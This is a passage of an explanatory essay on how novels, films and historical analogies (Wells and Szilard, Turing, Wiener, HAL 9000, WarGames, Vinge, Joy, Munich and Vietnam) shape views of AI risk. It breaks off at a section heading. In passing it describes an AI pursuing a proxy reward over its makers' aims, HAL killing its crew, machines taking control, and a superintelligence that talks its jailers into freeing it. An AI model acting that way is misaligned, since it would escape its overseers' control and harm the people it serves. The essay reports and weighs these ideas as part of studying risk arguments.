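# How cultural works and historical analogies shape AI researchers' and executives' views of AI risk

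## How stories and past events enter a judgement about AI risk

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often explain its dangers by referring to a novel, a film, or a historical event such as the making of the atomic bomb. Some say that a book first drew them to the subject. Others cite past events to argue that their own policies are wise. It is much harder to show that these works and events change what people believe or do than to show that people cite them.

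In 2014 Alex Turner, then a student at Grinnell College in Iowa, scrolled past an article in which Elon Musk worried about human extinction from AI, and rolled his eyes. He reconsidered in 2018. Some years later, while finishing a dissertation on reducing that risk, he gave a talk to computer science students at Grinnell called *You Should Read HPMOR*. He advised them to read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky whose hero tries to improve his own thinking using cognitive psychology. Turner said the book had taught him to care about the state of the world and to want better ways of thinking. Max Harms (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction*, counts him among several researchers whom the book helped bring into work on AI risk.

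Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, used the past differently, to defend a course that his company was already on. His open letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, began with the history of Linux, a free operating system that anyone may read and alter the source code of, and that overtook its closed rivals. He argued that AI would develop in a similar way. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) a year earlier. Linux may also have influenced his thinking before the letter.

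Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, up to extinction. Much of the argument about it concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Harms, a novelist and researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Robert Wiblin in an October 2025 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that engineers can study the wreck of a crashed aeroplane and try again, but if a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody is left to try again. Sceptics also use comparisons. Harms recalled the computer scientist Andrew Ng's remark that worrying about AI safety is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Both sides have to draw on cases they know because there are no past superintelligences from which to estimate how often they end in disaster.

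### The form of a historical analogy

A historical analogy is an inference that because a present case resembles a past one in some respects, it will resemble it in others. The familiar case is the source, and the new case to which someone applies it is the target. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, describe the reasoning in steps. A person recalls a source, matches its elements with those of the target, and then infers further likenesses from the ones already found. When the purpose is to predict, the inference takes this form:

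- X led to Y.
- X′ resembles X.
- So X′ will lead to Y′.

Anyone can check the earlier situation, its outcome and the present situation, at least in principle, but the predicted outcome has not happened yet. The prediction therefore depends on the assumption that whatever caused the earlier outcome is also at work in the present situation. Such a likeness in causes is a structural similarity, whereas a likeness in appearance, setting or participants is a surface similarity and need not affect the outcome.

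Zuckerberg's comparison shows the difference. X is the publication of the Linux source code, Y is a system that became more secure and more widely used than its closed competitors, and X′ is the publication of an AI model's weights. X and X′ both put software on the internet for free and set a community of volunteers against companies that sell a closed product, but these similarities did not make Linux secure. Linux became secure largely because a programmer who reads source code can find the faulty line, see why it fails and send in a correction.

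Weights cannot be read that way. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, writes in his *About Me* that the team's job is to take a trained network and try to reverse engineer the algorithms it has learned, which would be pointless if people could look them up. 80,000 Hours introduced its 2025 interview with him by noting that until a couple of years before, researchers had had fairly little insight into why models do what they do. The prediction about security therefore lacks its main support. It retains some weaker support, since outsiders who have the weights can run their own tests and report what they find. The prediction about wide use is better supported, because Llama, like Linux, is a free base that any firm can adapt. The Linux analogy is fairly good for predicting wide use but poor for predicting security, so it makes little sense to judge it as a whole.

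People can draw different lessons from the same past event. President Truman, asking Congress in July 1950 to send troops to South Korea, invoked the 1930s as proof that appeasement leads to war. This is the lesson of Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938. But one can also trace the Second World War to the harsh terms that the victors imposed on Germany at Versailles in 1919, which suggests a lesson of leniency. Ghilani and his co-authors argue that an analogy draws more on a representation of an event than on the event itself. Two people may therefore agree that the present resembles the years before 1939 and still recommend opposite policies.

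### Four things that a story or an episode can do

The word "influence" covers several effects, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

A cultural work can draw a person into a field. A reader of Harms's *Crystal* trilogy, novels about an AI, wrote in a comment on one of his essays that the books were a major reason for their concern about AI safety and led them directly to the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In that account, much of the argument came from Bostrom rather than the novels. *What AI researchers read*, which draws on interviews with twenty British researchers, also lists career choice among six roles of literature. Recruitment of this kind affects who works on a problem but does not determine what they conclude about it.

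A work can also supply words and images. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter about Bostrom, calls the "paperclip maximiser" his most famous contribution. In this thought experiment, a powerful AI pursues making paperclips at the expense of everything else, including people. The image is easy to remember and saves a long explanation. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 metaphors for AI, including a brain, an alien, a tool and a nuclear weapon, and argues that each draws attention to some problems and away from others. For instance, officials who think of an AI system as a product will turn to product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing the system.

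In the institute's example from Soviet history, the choice of metaphor seems to have steered a whole research programme. In the early 1950s Soviet campaigners denounced cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected its comparison of man and machine. Soviet scientists came to regard computers as tools to think with and largely left thinking machines to the Americans. Their Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Because there was also a state campaign, one cannot say how much of this was due to the metaphor alone.

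Stories and past events also shape expectations about causes, which bear most directly on a judgement of risk. Harms's interview with Wiblin contains a full example, taken from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more copies of their genes, partly by giving them a desire for sex. Humans then invented birth control, which let them satisfy that desire without copying their genes. According to the argument, training may likewise reward an AI for something that accompanies what its makers want, such as a thumbs-up from a user. Once the AI has new powers and surroundings, it may keep pursuing the thumbs-up even when that no longer indicates anything of value.

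This analogy tries to show a structural similarity by naming a mechanism, in which selection acts on a stand-in for the real aim and the environment then changes. A critic can dispute that mechanism, for example by arguing that engineers can monitor a model during training and correct it, while natural selection has no equivalent. An image of a hostile robot contains much less for a critic to dispute.

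Fiction can also give readers causal and factual beliefs, sometimes without their noticing. Harms admits that he once assured a stranger at a party that the Disney corporation did not own Disney World. He had read this in a science fiction novel some years earlier and had come to remember it as a surprising fact.

A story or past event can also justify a choice that someone made on other grounds. Ghilani and colleagues note that case studies find politicians using analogies both to decide what to do in unfamiliar situations and to defend their decisions. Such a justification can still win over legislators, employees or the public, and a leader who has relied on a comparison for years may find it awkward to drop. But it is poor evidence of why the leader made the choice.

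### Three tests of influence

Claims that a book or an event influenced somebody are easy to make, and most of them are plausible. Three questions help to sort them:

1. Did the exposure come before the view?
2. Would the person probably have held the view anyway?
3. Did a decision follow?

Turner's case is reasonably good evidence that a story influenced a judgement about AI risk. He does not say when he read the novel, but he presents it as advice he would have given himself in 2012. This suggests that he read it after that, and probably before he changed his mind about AI in 2018. It is harder to say whether he would have reached the same view without the book. He reports that his psychology classes at Grinnell did not even make him realise that he should try to think better, so the novel apparently added something that the classes had not. On the other hand, he tells the students that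 they can get the same benefits in other ways, and he says that in 2018 he ignored the news and sought out the best arguments on each side of the debate. Those arguments might have persuaded him whatever he had read before. He certainly acted on his new view, by writing a dissertation.

Any programmer of Zuckerberg's generation knew about Linux long before Meta had a language model to release, so his knowing about it first is almost no evidence that the analogy shaped Meta's decision. In the letter where he compared Llama to Linux, he also explained that Meta does not make its living by selling access to AI models, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost a rival. That is a sufficient commercial reason, and it would have held if Linux had never existed. Meta also decided to release Llama 2 before he wrote the letter. The letter may have helped to keep the policy in place, but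 it is not evidence that the analogy produced it.

Harms asks the second question about himself. He grew up on Frank Herbert's *Dune* and became a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to carry people beyond their present biological limits. He concedes that some inborn disposition may explain both his taste in fiction and his belief. It is usually hard to tell whether science fiction led its readers to work on AI, because teenagers who like such novels also tend to like computers, and would quite possibly have entered the field even if they had read other books.

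The third question is the most demanding, and cases outside AI better show what a good answer looks like. A commenter on Harms's essay mentions that Matt Hancock, the British health secretary during the Covid pandemic, reportedly ordered 100 million doses of vaccine instead of 30 million because of the film *Contagion*. If the story is accurate, it shows who the film influenced, when, and by how much (70 million doses), details that are missing from a remark that a film "made me think".

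How much weight each test should carry depends on the kind of influence. Someone who says that a novel recruited them is claiming that the novel came first and that they would not have joined without it. An executive who uses a past event to persuade a parliament may fail both of those tests and still affect the law. In that case, the relevant change is in the legislators' views.

### What counts as evidence

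Most of what is known about influence on AI researchers comes from their own accounts. Only the person who read a book can describe what it felt like to be persuaded by it, but people tend to simplify their pasts when they recall them. Harms writes in the body of his essay that he grew up reading *Dune* and became someone who thinks about superintelligence all day, but he says in a footnote that he came to the field by stumbling on Yudkowsky's technical work. Both can be true, but someone who read only the body of the essay would draw a different conclusion about fiction's influence than someone who read only the footnote.

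Self-reports also come from a selected group, because people whom no novel ever moved seldom write essays about it. Harms concedes that for every person who chose a career because of a story, there will be several who did not. Writers may also have a motive to overstate a story's influence. Harms published the essay on the day his new novel came out, and Turner was urging students to read the book he praised. One commenter thinks people instead understate the influence of stories, because serious people are embarrassed to admit that a film or a children's story changed their minds. The two biases may cancel out in a large sample, but no one has shown that they do.

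Documents of the time (letters, diaries, e-mails, drafts, lists of books borrowed) are better than later recollections for establishing the order of events, since a letter from 1950 cannot reflect what its author came to believe in 1980. For *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) assembled an archive from the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to trace the part literature played in his life and work. But papers survive unevenly, and a novel on someone's shelf proves only that they owned it. Public documents also record the reasons an author wanted others to hear. Zuckerberg's letter, for example, is excellent evidence of what he argued in July 2024 but much weaker evidence of what motivated him in 2023.

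Experiments can test whether people would have held the same view anyway, which is the question the other two kinds of evidence handle worst. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, so any later difference between the groups must come from the reading or from chance. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky found that people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards policing and punishment, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health-style remedies. The metaphor shifted some opinions at the margin, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that a majority of the "virus" readers still preferred law and order.

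Participants in these experiments are mostly students or paid volunteers, who read a page or two and then answer questions that have no consequences. Their position is very different from that of a researcher who has known a novel since the age of fifteen, or an executive who has committed billions of dollars. Across four experiments on political forecasts, Ghilani and colleagues found that historical lessons had a very small average effect, which tended to be larger when participants knew less about the present case. This gives some reason to expect weaker effects among experts, but it is unclear who counts as an expert on AI risk. An engineer may know a great deal about today's models but have no experience of a superintelligence, and may be as open to a well-chosen story on that subject as anyone else.

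## Novels, myths and films behind the first warnings, 1914 to 2000

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had never worked on the atomic nucleus when he read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* in Berlin in 1932. Wells had written it in 1913, borrowing much of the science from a popular book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy. In the story, scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, industry comes to run on atomic energy, and atomic bombs destroy the major cities in a world war that begins in 1956. The survivors set up a world government.

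Two years after reading it, and eleven years before the first atomic bomb was built, Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction, the process that drives such a bomb. He arranged for the British government to keep the patent secret, and later said he had wanted secrecy because he had read Wells.

### Wells and the secret patent

In *Reminiscences*, a memoir edited from tape recordings, Szilard (1968) recalled that H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* made a very great impression on him, but that he took it as fiction and did not wonder whether such things could happen. In September 1933, as a refugee in London, he read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed talk of industrial atomic energy as moonshine. Szilard thought about this as he walked, and while he was crossing Southampton Row it occurred to him that if an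 element split when it absorbed one neutron and gave off two, those two could split two more atoms, which would give off four, and so on. After eighty doublings, the number of neutrons exceeds 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

None of this came from Wells, whose bombs contain an invented element and explode for weeks. The novel did give Szilard a picture of what atomic energy might do to the world. When he applied for the patent in the spring of 1934, he did not want it published because he understood what a chain reaction would mean. "I knew it because I had read H. G. Wells," he said. In Britain an inventor could keep a patent secret only by assigning it to the government, so he assigned his to the Admiralty, and it stayed secret until 1949.

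Wells's novel is needed only to explain why Szilard kept his patent secret, since he had other reasons to file it. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Harms works, looked into Szilard as an early example of someone trying to avert a predicted danger. A historian told its interviewer that Szilard was already a prolific filer of patents, and that physicists of his generation used them to steer any profits back into science. Secret patents, however, were unusual.

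Szilard certainly read the book first, and a letter from the time supports his recollection. His correspondence with Britain's General Electric Company (1934) includes a letter to its head, Sir Hugo Hirst, dated 17 March 1934, five days after Szilard filed his first patent application. He enclosed Wells's novel and recommended three paragraphs on the new source of energy, calling the rest rather boring. He wrote that all this was moonshine, of course, borrowing Rutherford's word, but he suspected that the writers might prove better than the scientists at forecasting the industrial uses of physics.

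The letter shows that the novel was on his mind in the month he began filing. But he wrote nothing in it about bombs or secrecy, and the parts he called boring presumably included the atomic war. He may have avoided these subjects out of tact, since he hoped to interest the company in his inventions. The company turned down his first proposal, a way of making substitutes for radium, that July.

Szilard's later explanations also vary. In 1957 he told Samuel Glasstone that he had wanted secrecy because he was convinced a working chain reaction could set off violent explosions, and he did not mention Wells. The two accounts are compatible, since he may have got that conviction from the novel, but a physicist who understood the chain reaction could have thought of explosions unaided. The sentence about Wells comes from tapes Szilard recorded about 25 years after the event. In *England 1933*,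 a draft for his memoirs, he again recalled that the novel had not struck him as a prophecy when he read it. He also dated its publication to 1933, nineteen years too late.

Szilard might well have kept the patent secret even if he had never read Wells, since it described a possible explosive and he needed little prompting to prepare for the worst. In 1930 a speech by the German banker Hjalmar Schacht alarmed him, and he moved all his money to Switzerland. In early 1933 he kept two packed suitcases in his room in Berlin. He left for Vienna on an empty train, and the next day the Nazis stopped the same train at the frontier and interrogated everyone on board. But he did not get the worry about the patent from his colleagues. He told G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, both physicists in London, about the chain reaction, and neither showed any enthusiasm.

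The decision that followed protected very little, because nobody had yet discovered fission and the patent did not describe a device that would have worked. Szilard had hoped to use beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published value for the mass of helium was wrong. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, since he could not make the process work. A few weeks later the physicist Eugene Wigner told him that Otto Hahn had split uranium, and on 26 January Szilard cancelled the withdrawal by telegram. In another draft, *America 1938 through November 1940*, he remembered saying to himself, "H.G. Wells, here we come!"

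Wells's novel did not keep Szilard believing in the chain reaction while his experiments were failing. He took the war Wells described seriously when he could see a physical route to it, first in 1933 and again in 1939, when he began urging other physicists to withhold their results. Wells probably influenced this secrecy by giving Szilard an idea of the consequences before he knew of any physics that could produce them. It is much less likely that only Wells could have had this influence.

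### Butler's machines and Turing's joke

Szilard had a novel about the technology he was working on, but the first people to build computers had mostly older and stranger works to draw on. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published a newspaper letter that applied Darwin's new theory of evolution to machines. He developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a traveller finds a country whose people long ago destroyed most of their machinery. A professor had persuaded them that machines were evolving much faster than humans and would become their masters.

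Alan Turing, who had laid much of the theoretical groundwork for the computer, gave a talk in about 1951 called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He questioned the common claim that you cannot make a machine think for you. Towards the end, he assumed that intelligent machines were possible and asked what would follow. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in the way Samuel Butler mentions in his novel *Erewhon*.

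Turing's forecast that machines would take control doesn't depend on its closing reference to Samuel Butler's novel Erewhon. He had already given his reasons, and the reference reminded a British audience of a story it knew. He repeated the prediction made by Butler's professor but left out that the citizens believe the professor and smash the machines before they can take over. In a BBC broadcast of May 1951, Turing did mention a milder remedy, imagining that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he thought, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He expected the danger, if it came at all, within the next thousand years.

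Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads these passages as satire with a serious purpose, aimed at intellectuals who feared for their jobs and standing, and counts Butler and Charles Dickens among Turing's models for it. He finds the same argument in Turing's writings every year from 1947 to 1951, which makes it hard to dismiss as a passing joke. He also thinks that Turing expected such machines and hoped they would help to distribute power in society. On this reading, people who quote the sentence about machines taking control as an early warning are right that Turing was making a forecast, but may be wrong to think he feared the outcome.

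Other founders of the field read widely but did not take up the subject of danger. Wiscomb traces Herbert Simon's path from the Greek and Roman tragedies he read and translated, through his first book, *Administrative Behavior*, to the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems. Simon also discussed free will with the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges. In Wiscomb's account, literature affected how Simon modelled a thinking person, and therefore how he built a machine.

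### The broom and the checkers player

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), relied more heavily on a fairy tale than Turing did on Butler. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) considered a machine that learns to fight by playing a war game. The machine pursues victory as the game's rules define it. Wiener warned that if those rules do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points and lose everything the country cares about, including national survival.

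Wiener then turned to the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who makes a broom carry water in his master's absence and has nearly drowned by the time the master returns. In Goethe's version, the boy has forgotten the word that stops the broom. He splits it with an axe, and both halves keep fetching water. His order left out something he took for granted, and he cannot interrupt the servant carrying it out. Wiener argued that fast machines could put people in the same position, because a machine may have finished acting before its slow human operators notice that anything is wrong.

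Wiener made the same point in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) with a crueler example, W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A couple wish on a magic paw for £200, and they get exactly that sum when their son dies in the machinery at his factory and his employers send it as compensation.

The servant in these tales does not have to be wicked. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, disputed Wiener's 1960 article within months. Samuel had written a program that learned to play checkers, and Wiener had used machines of that kind as examples. Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* in September 1960 under Wiener's title, with "A Refutation" added. He wrote that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, he argued, and apart from the occasional malfunction it produces nothing that people have not put in. He held that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it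 derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

Much of this does not answer Wiener's argument, since the broom has no will either. It carries water because the boy told it to, and he nearly drowns. Subsidiary intentions are also where the trouble starts, because a machine that works out its own intermediate steps may arrive at some that its programmer would have forbidden. Samuel had reported in 1959 that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, and such a programmer can hardly foresee every move.

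But Samuel was right about the genie. A fairy tale gives the servant unlimited power from the start, and in 1960 that was the assumption that most needed defending, because machines could do very little. He was also right to place the responsibility on the people who give the instructions. The two men still disagreed about whether people can correct a bad instruction in time, and they could not settle that with a fable or a checkers program.

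There is little evidence that the present concern with AI systems that pursue the wrong goal came from Wiener's broom. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people had long discussed AI risk, records its writer's surprise at how strongly Wiener's passages overlapped with the forum's own themes. Readers who had learned the argument from Wiener would not have been surprised, so at least some people on the forum seem to have met it elsewhere or come up with it themselves.

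### Good, Minsky and the computer in *2001*

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker, came closest among the pioneers to crediting science fiction with an argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that this point was so seldom made outside science fiction, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take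 science fiction seriously."

He did not mention any particular story there, and his argument does not depend on one. He acknowledged that novelists had the idea first, but his remark does not show whether he learned it from them.

Soon afterwards, the director Stanley Kubrick consulted Good and Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). In the novel he wrote alongside the film, Arthur C. Clarke credited both men by name with a fictional breakthrough of the 1980s that made the ship's computer, HAL 9000, possible. HAL kills most of the crew. In the novel, it does so because it cannot reconcile orders to conceal the mission's purpose with its duty to inform the same people truthfully. Wiener would have recognised this problem of conflicting instructions. Kubrick's film leaves the motive much more obscure.

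AI researchers influenced *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which complicates later appeals to the film. Someone who finds HAL convincing and then learns that AI researchers had similar worries may think that two independent sources agree, when the film partly reflects the views of those same researchers.

Working on the film does not appear to have frightened Good. He had opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good revisited this claim in autobiographical notes in 1998, thirty years after the film. In those notes, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", and gave international competition as a reason people would fail to stop the machines from taking over.

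### *WarGames* and the president's question

In the summer of 1983 the film *WarGames* reached someone who could issue orders. In the film, a teenager looking for unreleased computer games accidentally dials into a military computer that controls America's missiles and starts a round of "Global Thermonuclear War". The computer does not distinguish the game from a real war.

According to Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, *Dark Territory* (2016), the *WarGames* screenwriters Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes wondered whether an outsider could really get into the military's air defence computers. They rang Willis Ware, a computer security expert at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, and he told them it was possible. The computers were supposedly closed to the outside, but some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a line open, so anyone who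 happened to dial the right number could get in.

President Reagan watched the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about nuclear arms with advisers and members of Congress, he put the agenda aside and retold the plot. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which made the protection of sensitive government computers a national policy and gave the National Security Agency the central role. Many in Congress disliked giving an intelligence service a say over civilian computers, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 moved most of that role to a civilian agency.

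This is better evidence of influence than most, because the film was followed by the question and then by a review that ended in a signed directive. Washington would probably have taken up the subject even if Reagan had not seen the film, though perhaps later and at a lower level. That same summer the FBI tracked down the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere, and one of them testified to a House subcommittee in September.

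The film drew the president's attention to a problem the government already knew about. Ware had published a paper on the weakness of shared computers in 1967, and he had chaired a Pentagon study of the problem that reported in 1970. The government therefore had the facts Vessey needed, but they did not reach the president in a form that made him ask about them until two screenwriters, who had learned them from Ware, wrote the film.

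Reagan's government also acted on only part of the plot of *WarGames*. NSDD-145 deals with foreign powers, terrorists and criminals who intercept messages or break into computers. It does not address the danger of giving control of weapons to a machine that cannot tell a simulation from a war, which was Wiener's subject and occupies the second half of the film. A viewer could reasonably have drawn either lesson, but the officials who answered Reagan's question already had a programme for computer security.

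### Vinge, Joy and the bomb

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and science fiction novelist. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He wrote that he would be surprised if this intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

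Vinge started from Good's intelligence explosion but rejected the idea that the machine would be docile. He argued that a mind so far beyond ours would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits. He also did not expect confinement to work. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" for the jailers that would happen to set the prisoner free. One possible reply is that people can choose how fast the AI runs and ignore its advice, although an AI whose advice they always ignore is of no use to them.

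He also offered the experience of his fellow novelists as a sign of what was coming. Writers who tried to tell realistic stories about the further future, he said, increasingly felt an opaque wall across it, because they could not write convincingly about characters much smarter than themselves. This is weak evidence, because superhuman minds would be just as hard to imagine if nobody ever built one. He based his dates on the growth of computer hardware, not on the novelists' experience.

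Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, discussed both fiction and the atomic bomb in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for *Wired* in April 2000. He had grown up on Robert Heinlein, Isaac Asimov and *Star Trek* without being alarmed by them, and had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction. In 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom he respected, told him they were a near-term possibility, and Joy took the idea seriously from then on. Szilard, too, had known the fictional version for some time before a technical reason made him believe it.

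Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the building of materials and machines atom by atom) because their products might copy themselves. He took his evidence about how scientists would behave from the Manhattan Project. Physicists had joined it because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, which Joy attributed to momentum. He inferred that researchers in the new fields would not stop on their own either, and he proposed "relinquishment", an agreement to give up certain lines of research.

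Joy noted that a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and huge plants, whereas he expected that small groups would be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. He said this made the danger worse than the nuclear one. It also weakens his remedy, because it is far harder to verify that nobody is pursuing an idea than to look for a uranium plant. Joy admitted that verification would be difficult and pointed to the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as a start. He applied the same position in 2005, when he and Kurzweil publicly criticised the decision to publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

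John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid answered Joy in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They accused him of tunnel vision for projecting the technologies forward without considering how society would react and change their course. Genetically modified food, for example, had recently looked unstoppable until public opposition put the companies on the defensive. Brown and Duguid also thought that robots able to reproduce and fend for themselves were too remote to justify the alarm.

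Their objection weakens Joy's generalisation from the Manhattan Project, because a secret wartime programme shuts out most of the people who would normally object. Szilard's later career also gives them some support. In the autumn of 1945, when the public knew about the bomb because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he and other physicists went to Congress and the newspapers to fight a War Department bill on the control of atomic energy. Szilard recalled with satisfaction that the bill never reached the floor of the House.

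## What research since 1973 shows about reasoning from history

Bill Joy reasoned from a single event his readers already knew, the Manhattan Project, when he concluded that researchers would not stop on their own. Historians and political scientists have studied this kind of reasoning in presidents and their advisers since the early 1970s, mostly in decisions about war. Psychologists have tested it on students, football coaches and voters. These researchers have explained fairly well how people come to think of one past event rather than another. They have found it harder to measure how much this matters, and only a few have checked whether predictions made this way come true.

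### Taking the first comparison that comes to mind

In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), the historian Ernest May found that historical analogies tended to mislead American foreign policy officials, because the officials relied on the first comparison that came to mind and did not test whether it fitted the case in front of them. The political scientist Robert Jervis came to a similar conclusion in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that people remember how an event turned out but pay little attention to what caused it, so the lessons they draw are superficial and too general. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) quotes his further point that decision-makers do not look at several analogies before choosing the most illuminating one.

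May's account of the Korean War is one of the better cases of a historical analogy influencing a decision. The American government had judged the Korean peninsula unimportant to its security. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Truman saw a repeat of what Mussolini, Hitler and Japan had done in the 1930s, and his administration reversed that judgement. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) calls May's account the most persuasive one of how the lessons of the 1930s influenced Truman. The reversal is better evidence of that influence than Truman's speech to Congress that July, which defended a policy he had already adopted. However, part of the record comes from Truman's memoirs, which he published several years later.

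Leaders have drawn opposite lessons from successive wars. British and French leaders of the 1930s believed that rigid diplomacy had caused the First World War, which helped make them conciliatory towards Germany, including in the Munich agreement. After Munich, the next generation resolved never to conciliate an aggressor again. In 1956 the British prime minister Anthony Eden, who had judged Hitler more accurately than most, saw President Nasser of Egypt as another Hitler after Nasser seized the Suez Canal. President Eisenhower did not accept the comparison, and when Britain and France sent troops, American pressure forced them to withdraw.

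Khong also gives the example of Woodrow Wilson, who worried early in the First World War that quarrels with Britain over American rights at sea would lead to war, as they had for James Madison in 1812. Wilson observed that he and Madison were the only two Princeton men to have become president. Their shared university is a surface similarity that had no bearing on the risk of war. The quarrel over shipping is a structural one, because British interference with American ships had helped to cause the earlier war. Wilson mentioned both together, and it is hard to tell which had brought Madison to mind.

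These cases show that leaders often fail to test their analogies. They are much weaker evidence that analogies usually lead to bad decisions, because historians tend to study disasters. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff explained that finding out whether two things go together requires four counts: how often both occur, how often each occurs without the other, and how often neither does. People attend mainly to the cases where both occur. So they remember Suez, where officials used an analogy and decided badly, but forget the sound decisions that officials reached by analogy and the bad ones they reached without any.

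One such sound decision came in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, partly because he feared repeating the mistakes that led to war in 1914 and partly because he did not want the United States to appear to be launching a surprise attack like Japan's on Pearl Harbor. Khong treats this as an exception, but nobody has done the full count that would show how rare such decisions are.

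### Vietnam and the charge of mere justification

Officials may also choose a policy for other reasons, such as containing communism or protecting the president at home, and look for a precedent afterwards. If so, the quality of the precedent hardly affects the decision. Khong studied how the United States decided to intervene in Vietnam in 1965 to answer this objection.

He argued that leaders use analogies for six tasks. Three concern the problem: defining the situation, judging what is at stake, and finding a course of action. The other three concern the options: estimating each one's chance of success, deciding whether it is morally right, and noticing its dangers. This is more specific than claiming that history influences people, and it lets a researcher ask which option a given analogy would favour.

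Three analogies mattered most in Khong's account. Munich suggested that the stakes were very high. Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954, suggested that the Americans would lose too. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, used it to argue against sending troops. Korea suggested that the United States could successfully defend the southern half of a divided country against the communist north. It also showed the risk of provoking China, which had entered the Korean War when American troops advanced towards its border. An official reasoning from Korea would therefore want to intervene but limit the attacks on North Vietnam, which is roughly what President Johnson chose to do.

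Khong compared the analogies that officials used in public between 1950 and 1966 with those they used in private. He drew on declassified documents and interviewed many of the participants, including Ball and Dean Rusk, who had been Johnson's secretary of state. The private use of analogies counts against the simplest form of the objection, since officials in a closed meeting don't need to impress voters, though they do have to persuade each other.

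On 21 July 1965 Johnson's advisers discussed whether to send 100,000 troops. Ball spoke against it, and Rusk, the defence secretary Robert McNamara and the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy attacked his arguments in turn. Then Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, asked: "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" Khong describes this as the final blow to Ball's case, but three of the most senior people in the room had already rejected it, so the remark probably changed little. It may still have expressed a belief that had shaped Lodge's view for years.

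The Korean analogy is the strongest part of Khong's argument because it explains the kind of war Johnson chose. A general wish to contain communism explains why he fought but not why he limited the war. Korea was officials' main reason for thinking that China would fight, although they could have worried about China without the analogy because it borders North Vietnam. Khong's interviews are weaker evidence because the people he interviewed already knew how the war had ended. He spoke to Ball, for example, in 1986. Analogies probably helped shape the decision, but the documents cannot show what Johnson would have done without them.

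### Why the wrong case comes to mind

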